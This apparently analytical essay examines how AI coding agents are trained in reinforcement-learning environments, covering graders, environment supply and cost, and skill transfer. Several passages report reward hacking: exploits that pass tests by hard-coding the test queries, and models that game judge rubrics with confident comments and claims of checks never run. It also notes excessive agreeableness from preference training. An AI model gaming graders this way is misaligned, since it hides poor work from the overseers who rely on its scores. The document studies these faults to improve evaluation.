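Hiding the tests stops an agent from editing them or copying their expected results. Rajan found some evidence that this helps. On 62 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line work, the attacker found exploits for only two, both after reading the grader. But SWE-bench Verified hides its tests too, and hiding a narrow or incomplete test doesn't fix it.

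Models can write additional tests, but many of them are wrong. In Rajan's experiment, 61.9% of the new tests failed on the correct solution. When a model judged whether a new test would block a particular exploit, it was right in only 31 of the 61 cases that could be settled by running the code. In one run, the judging model marked seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired, but only one was.

Running the tests gives much better results. Rajan kept a new test only if the correct fix passed and the wrong one failed, and found such tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes from the training data. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, which took engineers 404 hours. Rajan could still exploit 23 of 100 tasks from the repaired version. One exploit answered database queries from a table of the 16 queries used in the tests.

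This kind of checking needs a correct solution to compare against. One exists for a bug that has already been fixed, but not for a new product or a choice between two designs. For those tasks, developers use rubrics and model judges.

Judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while fixed rules more often reject right ones, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). A judge that is good at choosing the best of several attempts may still be a poor source of rewards. Han and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that a judge used for rewards must separate good attempts from bad ones and give well-calibrated scores. If scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the attempts scored at 0.8 are good.

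The main objection to a learned judge is that a model can learn to game it. If the judge gives higher marks to code with confident comments and a long list of checks, the model will write more of both, whether or not it ran the checks. Zhang cites research in which models exploited rubrics more as training went on, and other research in which stronger models made errors that were harder to detect.

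Dylan Patel and AJ argue that judges improve too, because a model that reasons better understands a rubric better, so progress in training produces better judges for the next round. A judge can also run the code and check each claim, which makes it harder to fool than one that only reads. This seems most promising for work like code review, where the judge could test whether a reported bug exists. It helps less in judging whether a design will age well, because the judge has nothing to run.

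### Reviewers and simulated users

People can grade qualities that tests miss, but inconsistently. If all 47 human-written patches in METR's study were good, the maintainers who reviewed them wrongly rejected 32%. Under Rad and colleagues' formula, a model could still learn from such reviewers if their errors were random and they approved fewer than 68% of bad patches.

Some of reviewers' errors are systematic. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed automatic checks. For changes meant to tidy code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated AI-written changes lower than human ones, and 21 rated them higher. Hiding the author, as METR did, avoids this bias. In another survey, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 practitioners said they gave more weight to independent reasoning than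 to tests or explanations before approving AI-written code.

Reviewers can also be too lenient. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of the AI-written changes in its sample. Many of these introduced new warnings from code-checking tools, and some introduced possible security problems without any visible discussion.

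Human review is also too slow to score every attempt. If 1,000 tasks each get 64 attempts and each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing them all takes about 21,000 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work for one person. It makes more sense for people to review a small sample and use it to check the automatic graders.

An agent needs practice with customers to learn to handle vague requests, and a second language model can play the customer. Developers could give this model a description of what it wants, hidden from the agent, and let the agent ask it questions. Tests could then score whether the finished program meets that description, even though the original request was vague.

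Using a simulated customer works only if it behaves like a real one, and there is little public evidence that it does. Real customers forget things, contradict each other and change their minds when they see the first version, whereas a model with a written list of requirements can answer every question consistently. An agent trained with such a model might learn to extract the list without learning to help a customer who doesn't have one.

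Customer ratings have a different problem, which is that they can reward agreeableness. Dylan Patel and AJ partly blame training on user preferences for making GPT-4o excessively agreeable. An engineer who agrees to every request can keep customers very happy until the deadline arrives and the promised work isn't done.

### Grading by what happens next

Long-run maintenance tasks would come closest to grading early design decisions. In these tasks, an agent builds the first version of a program and then adds features it was not told about in advance. Developers could take the later requests from the history of a real project and score the agent on how many it completes and how much work each takes.

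The score would be noisy, because a later failure may have nothing to do with the original design. Suppose developers try two designs and run eight attempts at the later changes on each. If six succeed on the first design and three on the second, the difference could easily be luck. More attempts would settle which design is better, but each one may involve hours of work, and training needs many such comparisons.

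The result also depends on which agent does the later work. If it can read a million lines of code in a few minutes, a sprawling design may hardly slow it down, even if human colleagues would find the code very hard to work with. At a company where people and agents share the work, developers would have to include people in at least some of the tests.

Transfer could make up for some of this if practice on projects lasting a few days teaches a model to make sensible choices on a year-long project, but someone still has to find out whether those choices were sensible.

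## Whether enough good environments can be built, and at what cost

The supply premise is that developers can make enough good environments to teach the job, at a price AI companies will pay. Developers can already make hundreds of thousands of small coding tasks very cheaply. Tasks that resemble the rest of an engineer's work can each take a skilled person about a week to make, and checking them is a bigger obstacle than paying for them.

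### Where coding tasks come from

Developers take many of their tasks from old code changes, as in the DeepChem example, but very few changes are suitable. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) started with 29.5 million pull requests from the code-hosting site GitHub. Only 8.6 million included tests, and only 806,000 of those also had a linked description of the problem. The researchers dropped the less promising repositories, had an agent install the rest, ran the tests before and after each original fix, and removed vague or unreliable tasks. This left 32,079 tasks, about one for every 920 pull requests.

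Many of the losses come from failures to install old software. The agent had one try at each repository and succeeded for only about a fifth of them. On a separate set of 103 tasks, allowing ten tries instead of one raised the success rate from 27% to 63%, so a developer willing to pay for more tries could get more tasks from the same code. Private code is another source of tasks. Kourabi and Patel (2026) say in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that they believe buyers are acquiring failed startups just for their repositories.

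Developers can also create tasks by putting new bugs into working code. Kourabi and Patel describe how this works in SWE-smith, a collection of such tasks. A model adds a subtle mistake or undoes an old fix, or a simple program makes a change such as swapping the two branches of an "if" statement. Several small bugs can be combined into a harder task. Any change that breaks an existing test can become a task, so one installed repository can supply many.

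Inserted bugs may be less instructive than real ones, but the difference seems small. In *EnvHarness* (2026), an agent solved 52.1% of SWE-bench Verified with written lessons from ordinary benchmark environments, and 50.4% with lessons from the same number of SWE-smith environments, which use inserted bugs. The lessons didn't change the model's weights, so this is only indirect evidence about training.

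A much larger task is to rebuild a whole program from a description, which Mechanize calls replication training. The original program's tests can grade the copy. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes RepoFactory, a system that has automatically made 10,159 such tasks from Python projects. The typical original has 26 source files and 4,200 lines of code, whereas the typical fix in SWE-rebench V2 changes 34 lines in three files. Rebuilding a program takes sustained work, but as with the Bun port, someone else has already decided what the program should do.

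### What the collections contain

Public collections of environments have grown about a hundredfold since 2024. The sizes in the table come from *daVinci-Env*, by Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), who made the OpenSWE collection, and from Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, which describes how the company combined 23 collections in July 2026.

| Collection | Year | Tasks | Source of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
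| SWE-Gym | 2024 | about 2,400 | Code changes in 11 repositories |
| SWE-smith | 2025 | 88,130 | Mostly inserted bugs |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 2026 | 32,079 | Code changes in 3,617 repositories |
| OpenSWE | 2026 | 45,320 | Code changes in about 12,800 repositories |
| Prime Intellect | 2026 | about 365,000 | 23 collections, including the last three |

The figure of 365,000 overstates the supply of software engineering tasks, because about 137,600 of them are web searches and 28,600 are command-line tasks. That leaves about 198,000, and SWE-smith accounts for 42% of those.

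Many tasks also don't work. Prime Intellect checked several collections by testing whether the original fix passed the tests and the unchanged code failed them. It kept 4,522 of 4,578 tasks in one collection but only 2,232 of 4,703 in another. It kept 6,275 of the 32,079 tasks in SWE-rebench V2, partly because it dropped whole programming languages whose installations were broken. Badertdinov and colleagues, who built SWE-rebench V2, had already run every task three times, so a task that works for its makers can still fail on someone else's machines.

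The tasks are narrow, too. SWE-rebench V2 includes only projects that fit in a single container, which excludes systems made of several services, external databases and message queues. RepoFactory excludes programs that need outside services, internet access or a graphical interface. Engineers spend much of their time on such systems. A task made from an old code change also begins after someone has identified the problem and ends before anyone reviews or releases the fix.

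Developers have begun to fill these gaps. Kourabi and Patel describe environments that combine an imitation of Slack, a web browser and a code editor, so that a simulated colleague can ask for a change halfway through the work. *CompoWorld* (2026) has 448 imitation services, from email to databases, with 10,130 tools between them. About 22% of the services are for software development and operations.

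CompoWorld's software picks a few services and links them in a chain. An agent then writes a task in which each step needs information from the step before. The chain returns to at least one service after its information has gone out of date, so the model has to check it again. After training on 3,000 demonstrations and reinforcement learning on 1,000 tasks, a 35-billion-parameter model gained an average of 9.2 points across eight benchmarks. On AutomationBench, its success rate rose from 10% to 32%. Most of the tasks are closer to office work than to engineering, but the result suggests that training on a fairly small number of realistic tasks can improve a model a lot.

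### Harder environments

In *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents*, Jing, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made existing environments harder without changing any task's goal. In one task, an agent has to compare customer, bank and invoice records and report the discrepancies. In the original environment, it can just open three files. In the harder one, it has to look up links, prepare an export and rebuild an index before it can read the records. One model needed 3 tool calls in the original environment, but in the harder one it made 171 and ran out of turns before writing the report.

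Jing and colleagues tested whether harder environments produce better training data by fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 8,428 recordings from either the original environments or the harder ones. The same stronger model produced both sets of recordings. Models trained on recordings from the harder environments scored 7.0 to 14.6 points higher across all nine comparisons (three models on three benchmarks). The largest model scored 13.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 before this training, 23.6% after training on recordings from the original environments and 38.2% after training on those from the harder ones. Recordings from harder environments are probably longer, so part of the gain may come from more training text.

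The changes made environments much harder only when they built on each other. When each change was applied separately to the original environment, an agent solved 93% of a 15-task sample, compared with 7% when the changes accumulated. Across all 105 tasks in one benchmark, the agent's success rate fell from 83% to 60% after one round of changes, 17% after two and 8% after three, then changed little through the tenth. Most of the added difficulty is in accessing information, which engineers also have to do, but this doesn't make the underlying problem harder.

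RepoFactory changes the program that the agent has to build. It has a model revise each task for up to 12 rounds to raise a score

Q = A × C × S

*A* is 1 if the original program passes its tests and an empty project fails them, and 0 otherwise. *C* measures how closely the parts of the program depend on each other. In a program with *N* functions, it is the number of ordered pairs in which the first function can reach the second through calls, divided by *N*². *S* measures size:

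S = log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + number of outside libraries) − 2

A program with 4,200 lines and nine libraries has an *S* of about 2.6, and doubling the code adds 0.3. The score is quick to compute because no model has to attempt the task. But a model could raise the score by padding the code or connecting parts that don't need each other, so the score has to be judged by whether training improves.

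Training on revised tasks improves scores more than training on unrevised ones, though the revisions account for less than a quarter of the total gain. On NL2Repo-Bench, which also asks for whole repositories, a 35-billion-parameter model scored 23.8% before training, 41.3% after training on unrevised tasks and 46.4% after training on revised ones. In smaller experiments, revising tasks only for size raised the trained model's score from 30.2% in the early rounds to 32.9% in the last. Revising only for dependence between parts raised it unevenly from 30.2% to 32.5%.

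### More environments

The score on NL2Repo-Bench also rose with the number of RepoFactory environments, from 23.8% with none to 36.5% with 3,000 and 46.4% with 5,577. The model gained about 4.2 points per thousand environments up to 3,000 and 3.8 after that, so the rate was nearly constant, although *From Repositories to Training Environments* describes the gains as more pronounced after 3,000.

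That is encouraging for the supply premise, but the model learned by imitating recordings of Qwen3.8-Max, a much larger model that scores 55.9% on the same benchmark. Imitation usually helps less as a model gets closer to the one it imitates, and a company that already has the best model has no better one to imitate. More environments also meant more recordings, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped.

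Fu and colleagues found that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by roughly the same amount each time training doubled, with no sign of levelling off. Their curves plot the score against training steps, so they don't isolate the effect of the number of environments. Their smaller model scored 62.4% after training on OpenSWE and 50.2% after training on an older collection, SWE-rebench. The difference was much smaller for the larger model, which scored 66.0% and 63.4%. Compared with OpenSWE alone, combining the collections raised the larger model's score to 68.0% but lowered the smaller one's to 61.4%.

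Collections that helped an older model can also make a newer one worse. RepoFactory's developers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on recordings from six older collections and tested each resulting model on five benchmarks. Of the 30 scores, 23 were lower than the original model's. OpenSWE, which had worked well for models from the older Qwen2.5 series, lowered the newer model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 65.8% to 64.6%. The newer model had probably already learned most of what it could from such tasks, and imitating the recordings may have replaced some of its better habits. A company therefore has to keep buying or building new environments.

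Adding more types of environment can even hurt performance. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on visual tasks while keeping total computing power fixed. Performance did not rise steadily as they added types, and at some points it fell. One likely reason is that the model got less practice on each type. Learning one task also made the model worse at another. But when the researchers described the same scenes in text, training on a mixture instead of one environment at a time lowered performance by only 1.3%, compared with 10.7% for images. Coding agents work mostly with text, so they may suffer less. Zhu and colleagues also found that training on 30 environments chosen for the range of skills they required could beat training on the full set of 200.

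Nearly all the software results here come from fine-tuning on demonstrations. Badertdinov and colleagues did no reinforcement learning on their 32,079 tasks because a convincing run would have needed much more infrastructure. A better test of the supply premise would train copies of one model with reinforcement learning on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 environments, using the same compute for each.

### What a task costs

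Generating tasks automatically is cheap, but selecting the good ones adds a lot to the cost. Using a model to install the repositories in SWE-rebench V2 cost about $1,900, or 6 cents per finished task, not counting 26,400 hours of building the containers. Fu and colleagues spent $891,000 on their 45,320 environments, about $20 each. They spent another $576,000 having a model attempt the tasks and selecting the roughly 9,000 of suitable difficulty, which brought the total to about $163 for each environment they kept.

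Tasks made by people cost more. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task in January 2026. Especially complex software tasks could cost $20,000, but this was rare. An imitation website costs about $20,000, and a faithful replica of a complicated product like Slack costs about $300,000. Contracts often cost six or seven figures a quarter. Two founders said exclusive use costs four to five times as much.

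These prices suggest that simulated workplaces would cost less than the tasks set in them. A company could buy replicas of 100 complicated products for $30 million, and each replica can serve hundreds of tasks. At $2,000 per task, 1,000 tasks for each product would cost $200 million in total.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that companies should pay more for tasks because training on them is so expensive. They assume that a hard task will soon take 500,000 tokens per rollout, and they value those tokens at $15 per million, the price xAI charged for output from its Grok 4 model. With 64 rollouts, a group size they attribute to DeepSeek-R1, one training run costs

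500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 = $480 per task

If the company uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. Erdil and colleagues, who sell such tasks, compare spending only $100 on a task to putting cheap tires on a Ferrari.

The estimate could easily be too high. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses 64 rollouts per software task, but SPROUT uses eight, which would cut the five-run total from $2,400 to $300. The price of Grok 4 also includes profit. If running the model costs a third of what customers pay, the $2,400 falls to $800. Either change brings the figure within Greenblatt's range of $10 to $1,000. The length of rollouts varies just as much. Cui and colleagues' model wrote fewer than 50,000 tokens per task, but a task that takes millions of tokens would cost far more than Erdil and colleagues assume.

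Their reasoning also leaves out a cheaper way to avoid wasting compute, which is to test tasks before training on them. Suppose training on a task takes $2,400 of compute, and a company can buy either a reliable task for $2,000 or a $100 task that has a 50% chance of being useless. The reliable task costs $4,400 including compute. The company would have to buy and train on an average of two cheap tasks to get one good one, which costs $5,000. But if it first spends $120 on 16 trial rollouts of each cheap task and discards the useless ones, the cost per good task falls to $2,840. Paying for quality therefore makes most sense when a trial can't reveal the fault, for example when the grader rewards bad work, or when no cheap task teaches the same skill.

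In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that companies would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Five months later, Barber and Denain reported prices that were mostly still below that.

### A billion-dollar budget

According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. The number of tasks that would buy and the cost of training on them both depend on the price per task. The table assumes $2,400 of compute for every task, although the most expensive tasks would probably need more.

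| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Compute to train on them |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5 million | $12 billion |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion |
| $20,000 | 50,000 | $120 million |

A large AI company could afford any of these. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. The tasks and compute in the middle row would cost $2.2 billion, or about 12% of that. With the cheapest tasks, compute would cost far more than the tasks, which supports Erdil and colleagues' point that a company shouldn't choose tasks on price alone.

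Finding people to do the work would be much harder. Mechanize says that one of its engineers typically takes about a week to make a task. At that rate, 500,000 tasks would take about 10,000 engineer-years, and Mechanize employs around 35 people. Each task would probably also cost more than $2,000. If an engineer costs the company $300,000 a year, a week's work costs about $6,000 before any profit, and $1 billion would buy fewer than 170,000 tasks. A task priced at $2,000 must therefore take much less time, be made by lower-paid workers or be sold to several buyers.

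Nobody knows whether 170,000 such tasks would be too few or far more than necessary, because that depends on how well the skills generalise.

### Models that build environments

Models already do much of the routine work of building environments. Fu and colleagues used a group of agents to explore each repository, install it, write the grading script and diagnose failures. With 64 machines, they made all 45,320 environments in about two weeks. From 500 candidate repositories, RepoFactory made 169 working environments when it discarded every failure, and 347 when a model could try up to three repairs.

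Making an existing environment harder is also cheap. In Jing and colleagues' main experiment, each accepted change took a model an average of 89,000 tokens and less than two minutes. Even at $15 per million tokens, that would cost about $1.34, not including failed attempts or the cost of testing how hard the changed environment was.

Whoever builds an environment also needs a way to know the right answer. Mined tasks come with a human-written fix, and rebuilding tasks come with the original program. When a model creates a task by inserting a bug, the original code provides the answer, so the model can set a problem that it might not be able to solve. Jing and colleagues' method keeps the original goal and grader. All of these methods depend on a stock of existing work with known answers.

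A model that writes a new task has to work out the answer itself. CompoWorld's task-writing agent must complete its own task before the system accepts it. This rules out impossible tasks, but also tasks beyond the agent's ability, even though the agent can explore the services and choose the starting data first. A company training its strongest model most needs tasks that no existing model can do reliably. It could combine easy steps into long tasks or give the task-writing agent information that the model being trained won't have, but neither helps much when the missing skill is judgment about what to build.

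Language models can also imitate parts of a workplace that are too hard to program. When CompoWorld's agents can't write a reliable version of a tool, a language model generates the tool's responses and updates the simulated data. This allows environments to include more tools, but the model being trained may learn to deal with behaviour that the real tools would never show.

### Where quality control gets difficult

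Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said the hardest part of the business was keeping quality high while making more tasks. One founder said finding experts was fairly easy but managing them and checking their work was not. Buyers also have to make sure the people they pay aren't having a language model write the tasks. A researcher at an AI lab complained that developers often use AI to produce imitation websites with too many bugs to be useful for training.

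Automatic checks work best for faults that show up when the tests run. They can confirm that the original fix passes, but not that the description gives a model enough information to find another correct solution. Badertdinov and colleagues used language models as judges to filter out tasks with vague descriptions. They compared possible instructions for a single judge against human ratings and chose the version that wrongly flagged the fewest descriptions. Its recall was 10%, which appears to mean that it missed nine out of ten descriptions that people had judged too vague. The final system used three judges and kept a task only if all of them approved, so it should have caught more.

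Mechanize's engineers spend more time on quality assurance than on any other part of making a task. They read many attempts by the best available models to find out why each attempt failed. A failure is useful if, for example, the model made an important design decision without telling the people who would have objected. But sometimes the task is at fault. In one of the company's examples, the prompt included an instruction to push the finished work to the main branch. The model copied the repository and pushed its work to the copy's main branch. The grader checked only the original repository and gave the model a score of zero.

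Both kinds of failure produce the same low score, and an engineer has to read the attempt to tell them apart. After each correction to the grader, the engineer needs new attempts to test it, and Mechanize says waiting for them already slows the work. If one attempt takes a day and the grader needs ten rounds of correction, testing takes at least ten days, even with unlimited computing power. An engineer can start a second task while waiting, but someone still has to read the longer attempts.

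## Whether trained skill transfers, and whether agents can learn on the job

The transfer premise is that skills learned in simulated environments carry over to real jobs. Practice at fixing bugs seems to help agents fix bugs in unfamiliar repositories, but there is less evidence that it helps with other duties. Engineers also know a lot about their company's code and habits. Training environments rarely contain this knowledge, so an agent would have to learn it on the job. Leading models showed almost no learning of this kind in a July 2026 test, but some newer models had begun to show it by October.

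### Four distances

An agent that has practised on the DeepChem repair may next face tasks that are closer to or further from that training. The closest is a different bug in DeepChem, followed by a bug in a library it has never worked on. A project in another programming language is further away, as is work through an unfamiliar harness with different commands and output. The furthest is a new kind of duty, such as reviewing a colleague's change or ending an outage. A new job can easily involve all four kinds of change.

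### New tasks and new repositories

Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a coding agent on the easier tasks in SWE-Gym, which come from 11 repositories, and tested it on harder ones. The agent gained 4.8% on medium tasks and 3.6% on hard ones. With so few repositories, most of the harder tasks probably involved code the agent had already practised on. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that skills generalise well within one environment, and that training on easy tasks before hard ones helps further.

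Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (*SWE-RL*, 2025) tested transfer to new repositories by excluding every SWE-bench repository from training. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a bug report and the full text of the relevant files, and the model wrote its patch in one pass. They ran no tests during training. Instead, they rewarded each patch from 0 to 1 by how closely its text matched the original fix, and gave −1 to answers in the wrong format.

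When given the right files, the model fixed 5.4% of SWE-bench Verified bugs before training and 34.8% after. Much of that improvement came from learning the answer format: 12.2% of its answers were correctly formatted before training and 95.6% after. Of the correctly formatted answers, about 44% were right before training and 36% after. Before training, the model may have managed the format mainly on easier bugs, so the drop doesn't mean that training made it worse at debugging.

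A fairer comparison is with a second copy of the model, which Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on examples instead of training with reinforcement learning. This copy used the right format 96.2% of the time and fixed 29.6% of the bugs in unfamiliar repositories, about 5 percentage points less than the copy trained with reinforcement learning.

These repositories are also public, so the model may have read their code during pretraining, even though it did not train on them during reinforcement learning. An employer's private code would be less familiar.

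### New languages, tools and harnesses

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* compares how well models follow the conventions of five coding harnesses. The Qwen Team's own model was consistently good, while other models varied a lot across harnesses. This is a developer's claim about its own product, and following a harness's format is only a small part of using it well.

The Qwen Team trains its model on tasks in many programming languages so that the model learns the idioms, tools and runtime behaviour of each. This is a sensible way to build a product, but it doesn't show how well the model would do in a language it had never practised.

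The evidence about new tools is better. In *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) turned programming puzzles into tasks that a model solves by calling tools instead of writing a program. In one task, the model has to find the number closest to 8 in a sorted list it can't see, and it can only look up one element at a time. It finds 9, then 2, then 5, and answers 9.

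Du and colleagues made about 13,000 such environments, with an average of 6.5 tools each and a typical task length of 44 steps. Models that reason at length sometimes worked out the answer without using the tools, so the tasks were made harder for those models. After training, one 32-billion-parameter model scored 8.7 points higher on τ-Bench, which simulates customer service. It had not practised customer service, so it had probably learned something general about using tools.

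Training environments may not need to resemble the job. In experiments with simple simulated worlds, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that realism was not the main influence on transfer. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared models better for simulated science experiments than training on the more realistic ALFWorld. Environments helped more when they gave the model richer information about their state and required more planning. Reasoning step by step during training also helped preserve transfer.

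In the same experiments, training on examples before reinforcement learning helped models keep their existing skills but weakened transfer to subjects that the examples left out. If this is also true of software, Erdil and colleagues' plan to start with professional demonstrations and then use realistic workplaces could produce narrower agents than they expect. But an office is much more complicated than a box-pushing puzzle, so the finding may not apply.

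*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* found that training in several environments, in sequence or mixed together, substantially improved transfer. This supports training agents in varied environments, but it doesn't show how much variety they would need to do an engineer's job.

### New duties

Wei and colleagues also tested their models on five kinds of work that neither reinforcement learning nor the bug-fixing data had targeted. The fine-tuned model and the reinforcement learning model in the table started from the same Llama model.

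| Test | Llama | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Using software libraries | 28.8 | 25.0 | 28.8 |
| Predicting what code does | 61.2 | 71.8 | 73.6 |
| Mathematics, strict answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, relaxed format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

(The scores for libraries and for predicting code are averages of two tests.)

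Reinforcement learning improved four of the five kinds of work and left the use of libraries unchanged. But the gain in general knowledge was tiny, and most of the gain in mathematics came from following the answer format. The mathematics gain shrank from 10.5 points to 2.8 when the format was relaxed.

Whether fine-tuning did harm on average also depends on how strictly the mathematics is marked. If each kind of work counts equally, fine-tuning lowered the average from 63.2 to 61.8 with strict marking but raised it from 64.7 to 65.4 with relaxed marking. Still, the reinforcement learning model beat the fine-tuned one on every test.

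Later work tested tasks closer to an engineer's job. In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke recordings of agents' work into small steps to find skills that many tasks share. They then trained models on artificial exercises in those skills, such as finding a function or tracing what a piece of code depends on. Although the training included none of the three tasks tested, it raised one model's score by 25.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, 7.9 on a benchmark for writing tests, and 5.1 on a benchmark for building libraries.

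Training in ordinary bug-fixing environments transferred less well. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) reports that agents trained on two earlier collections, SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym, did well on SWE-bench but showed "limited generalization" to other coding benchmarks. The paper proposes a replacement for those collections. The replacement's training recordings contained more text and more tool calls, so some of its advantage may come from the amount of practice rather than the variety.

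All these duties end in code that a program can check. Practice at writing good tests is useful for reviewing a colleague's change, but it is much less clear that it helps an agent talk a customer out of a bad idea.

### Patel's dilemma

Even perfect transfer wouldn't tell an agent why one company's payment code contains an odd check. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Douglas and Bricken, based an argument on this kind of knowledge in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. It has three premises:

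1. Either AI models will soon learn on the job by themselves, or they won't.
2. If they will, training them in each skill beforehand is pointless.
3. If they won't, developers have to train them beforehand in nearly everything a job requires, which is impossible even for a single job.

If all three premises are true, training environments are either unnecessary or not enough. Patel was mainly arguing that AI able to automate 95% of knowledge work is not imminent, but the third premise also applies to a single engineering job.

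Patel supports this claim with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. The researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel replies that it wouldn't be worth building one training pipeline for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides and another for its next small task. He says human workers are valuable because they can learn such tasks without a custom pipeline for each.

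### If agents will soon learn on the job

The second premise is too strong. People learn on the job, but companies still prefer to hire engineers who can already program. Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach models common tools such as browsers and terminals once, instead of having every copy learn them, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

Training in advance may also teach models how to learn. Erdil and colleagues expect varied environments to produce this ability. A comment under Patel's essay, apparently by Kokotajlo, similarly suggests that enough varied environments might give models a general ability to act in the world, just as pretraining gave them a general understanding of it. An agent with that ability could take notes in an unfamiliar situation and work out what to do. If so, the environments would be worth building even if every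 skill they taught became obsolete.

Another reply is that AI companies need environments only to train an AI researcher, which can then invent a better way to learn. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. The commenter answers that AI only has to speed up the research. If the solution is 5 to 15 years away at the current pace, enough help with coding and experiments might cut that to 1 to 3 years.

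Patel also argues that the companies wouldn't need to teach a model to make PowerPoint slides, as they do now, if they expected it to automate AI research soon. But a company could expect that and still teach the model to make slides, because customers will pay for them in the meantime.

The first premise also has a problem, because learning on the job can improve gradually. Greenblatt has argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is similar to reinforcement learning. AI is worse at judging its own work and needs far more examples, but he considers both differences of degree. Patel also expected gradual progress. He predicted that AI companies would release an early form of continual learning in 2026, and thought it might take another 5 to 10 years to reach the human level. During those years, an agent would benefit both from training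 in advance and from a limited ability to learn at work.

### If they won't

If agents can't learn on the job, their training needs wide coverage, but perhaps not as wide as Patel suggests. Skills that transfer between repositories don't need a separate training environment for each repository. Software companies also write down much of what is particular to them in code, tests and old messages, which an agent can read on its first day.

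Suppose a company has 200 unwritten rules, each of which comes up once a month. An agent that starts out knowing none of them and never learns will make about 200 mistakes every month. If each correction has an 80% chance of sticking, the agent will make about 200 mistakes in the first month, 40 in the second and 8 in the third. Even imperfect learning would therefore greatly reduce the supervision it needs.

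The commenter under Patel's essay suggests that an AI company could learn even if its individual agents couldn't. Agents would report where they had failed, and other agents would build environments for the missing skills and train the next model on them. The model might need 1,000 times as many examples as a person, but with 10,000 copies at work, the company could collect them in a tenth of the time a person would take to collect their own.

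New models can improve quickly at a task without any one agent learning from long experience. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that leading models, which could barely win the card game Slay the Spire a few months earlier, won over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. These results don't show that anyone trained the models on the game.

Pooling experience works much less well for knowledge specific to one employer. Five copies of a model that needs 1,000 times as many examples as a person would take 200 times as long as one person to collect them. Experience at other companies can teach the model what kinds of unwritten rules to look for, but not which ones this company has. As a more extreme case, the commenter points out that nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 different wars. A company that replaces its main database once in ten years also offers little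 practice at that task.

### Where the practice would come from

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that shortages of training data will slow AI progress but not stop it. An intelligence explosion here means that AI does AI research and improves very quickly. Once AI can do that research, Forethought expects it to invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. Companies could then gather the training data for most jobs within a few months.

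Forethought argues that learning methods transfer much better than trained models do, so a method invented in a data centre could still work elsewhere. For example, a model trained on chess is bad at Go, but the method behind AlphaZero could train a model to play either game.

It predicts two problems along the way. Today's models understand their own technology partly because people have written millions of articles and programs about it, and there won't be a similar collection to learn from when AI invents a new technique. Improving the quality of training data will also become harder once models are better than the experts who now produce it.

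Forethought thinks these problems could make every step of progress take longer, while each step could still be faster than the last. If three steps would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months, making each 50% longer means they take 18, 12 and 7.5 months. Progress still accelerates, but the three steps take about 38 months in total instead of 25.

Forethought says that reinforcement learning still seems to generalise in a "fairly limited" way, and that automating AI research might require data on most parts of the work.

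Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, is more doubtful that AI could learn to do most work well by training inside a data centre. Reed argues that models become good at what they practise, and that AI companies have no records of people doing most kinds of work. For instance, they have plenty of advice about negotiation but few step-by-step records of real negotiations. Methods that learn from fewer examples don't help with the kinds of work for which companies have no examples.

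Practice in simulation may not be enough, because only checks against the real world can show whether an AI is improving at the real task. Some information also doesn't exist until people react to something. For example, nobody can look up whether customers will like a product they haven't been offered.

Reed and Forethought agree that AI needs contact with real work, but disagree about how much. Forethought thinks an AI that learns better could get enough of it in months. Reed expects a long, expensive period of putting AI into real businesses, and doubts that anyone could choose the best learning method without testing methods on a wide range of real problems.

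Reed treats coding as the obvious exception, because programmers' work is text and much of it is public. That helps with the coding part of an engineer's job, but not with finding out what a customer wants. AI companies employ engineers who do the whole job, and Forethought expects these companies to study where AI fails at their own research and build training to fix it. They could do the same for engineering. But an AI company's engineers are unusual, and an agent trained on their work might still have trouble at a bank with 30-year-old software.

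### Forms of memory

An agent can store what it learns on the job in several places. Suppose an agent added an odd-looking payment check to a file in March because one bank sends some refunds twice. In September, someone asks it to tidy the file.

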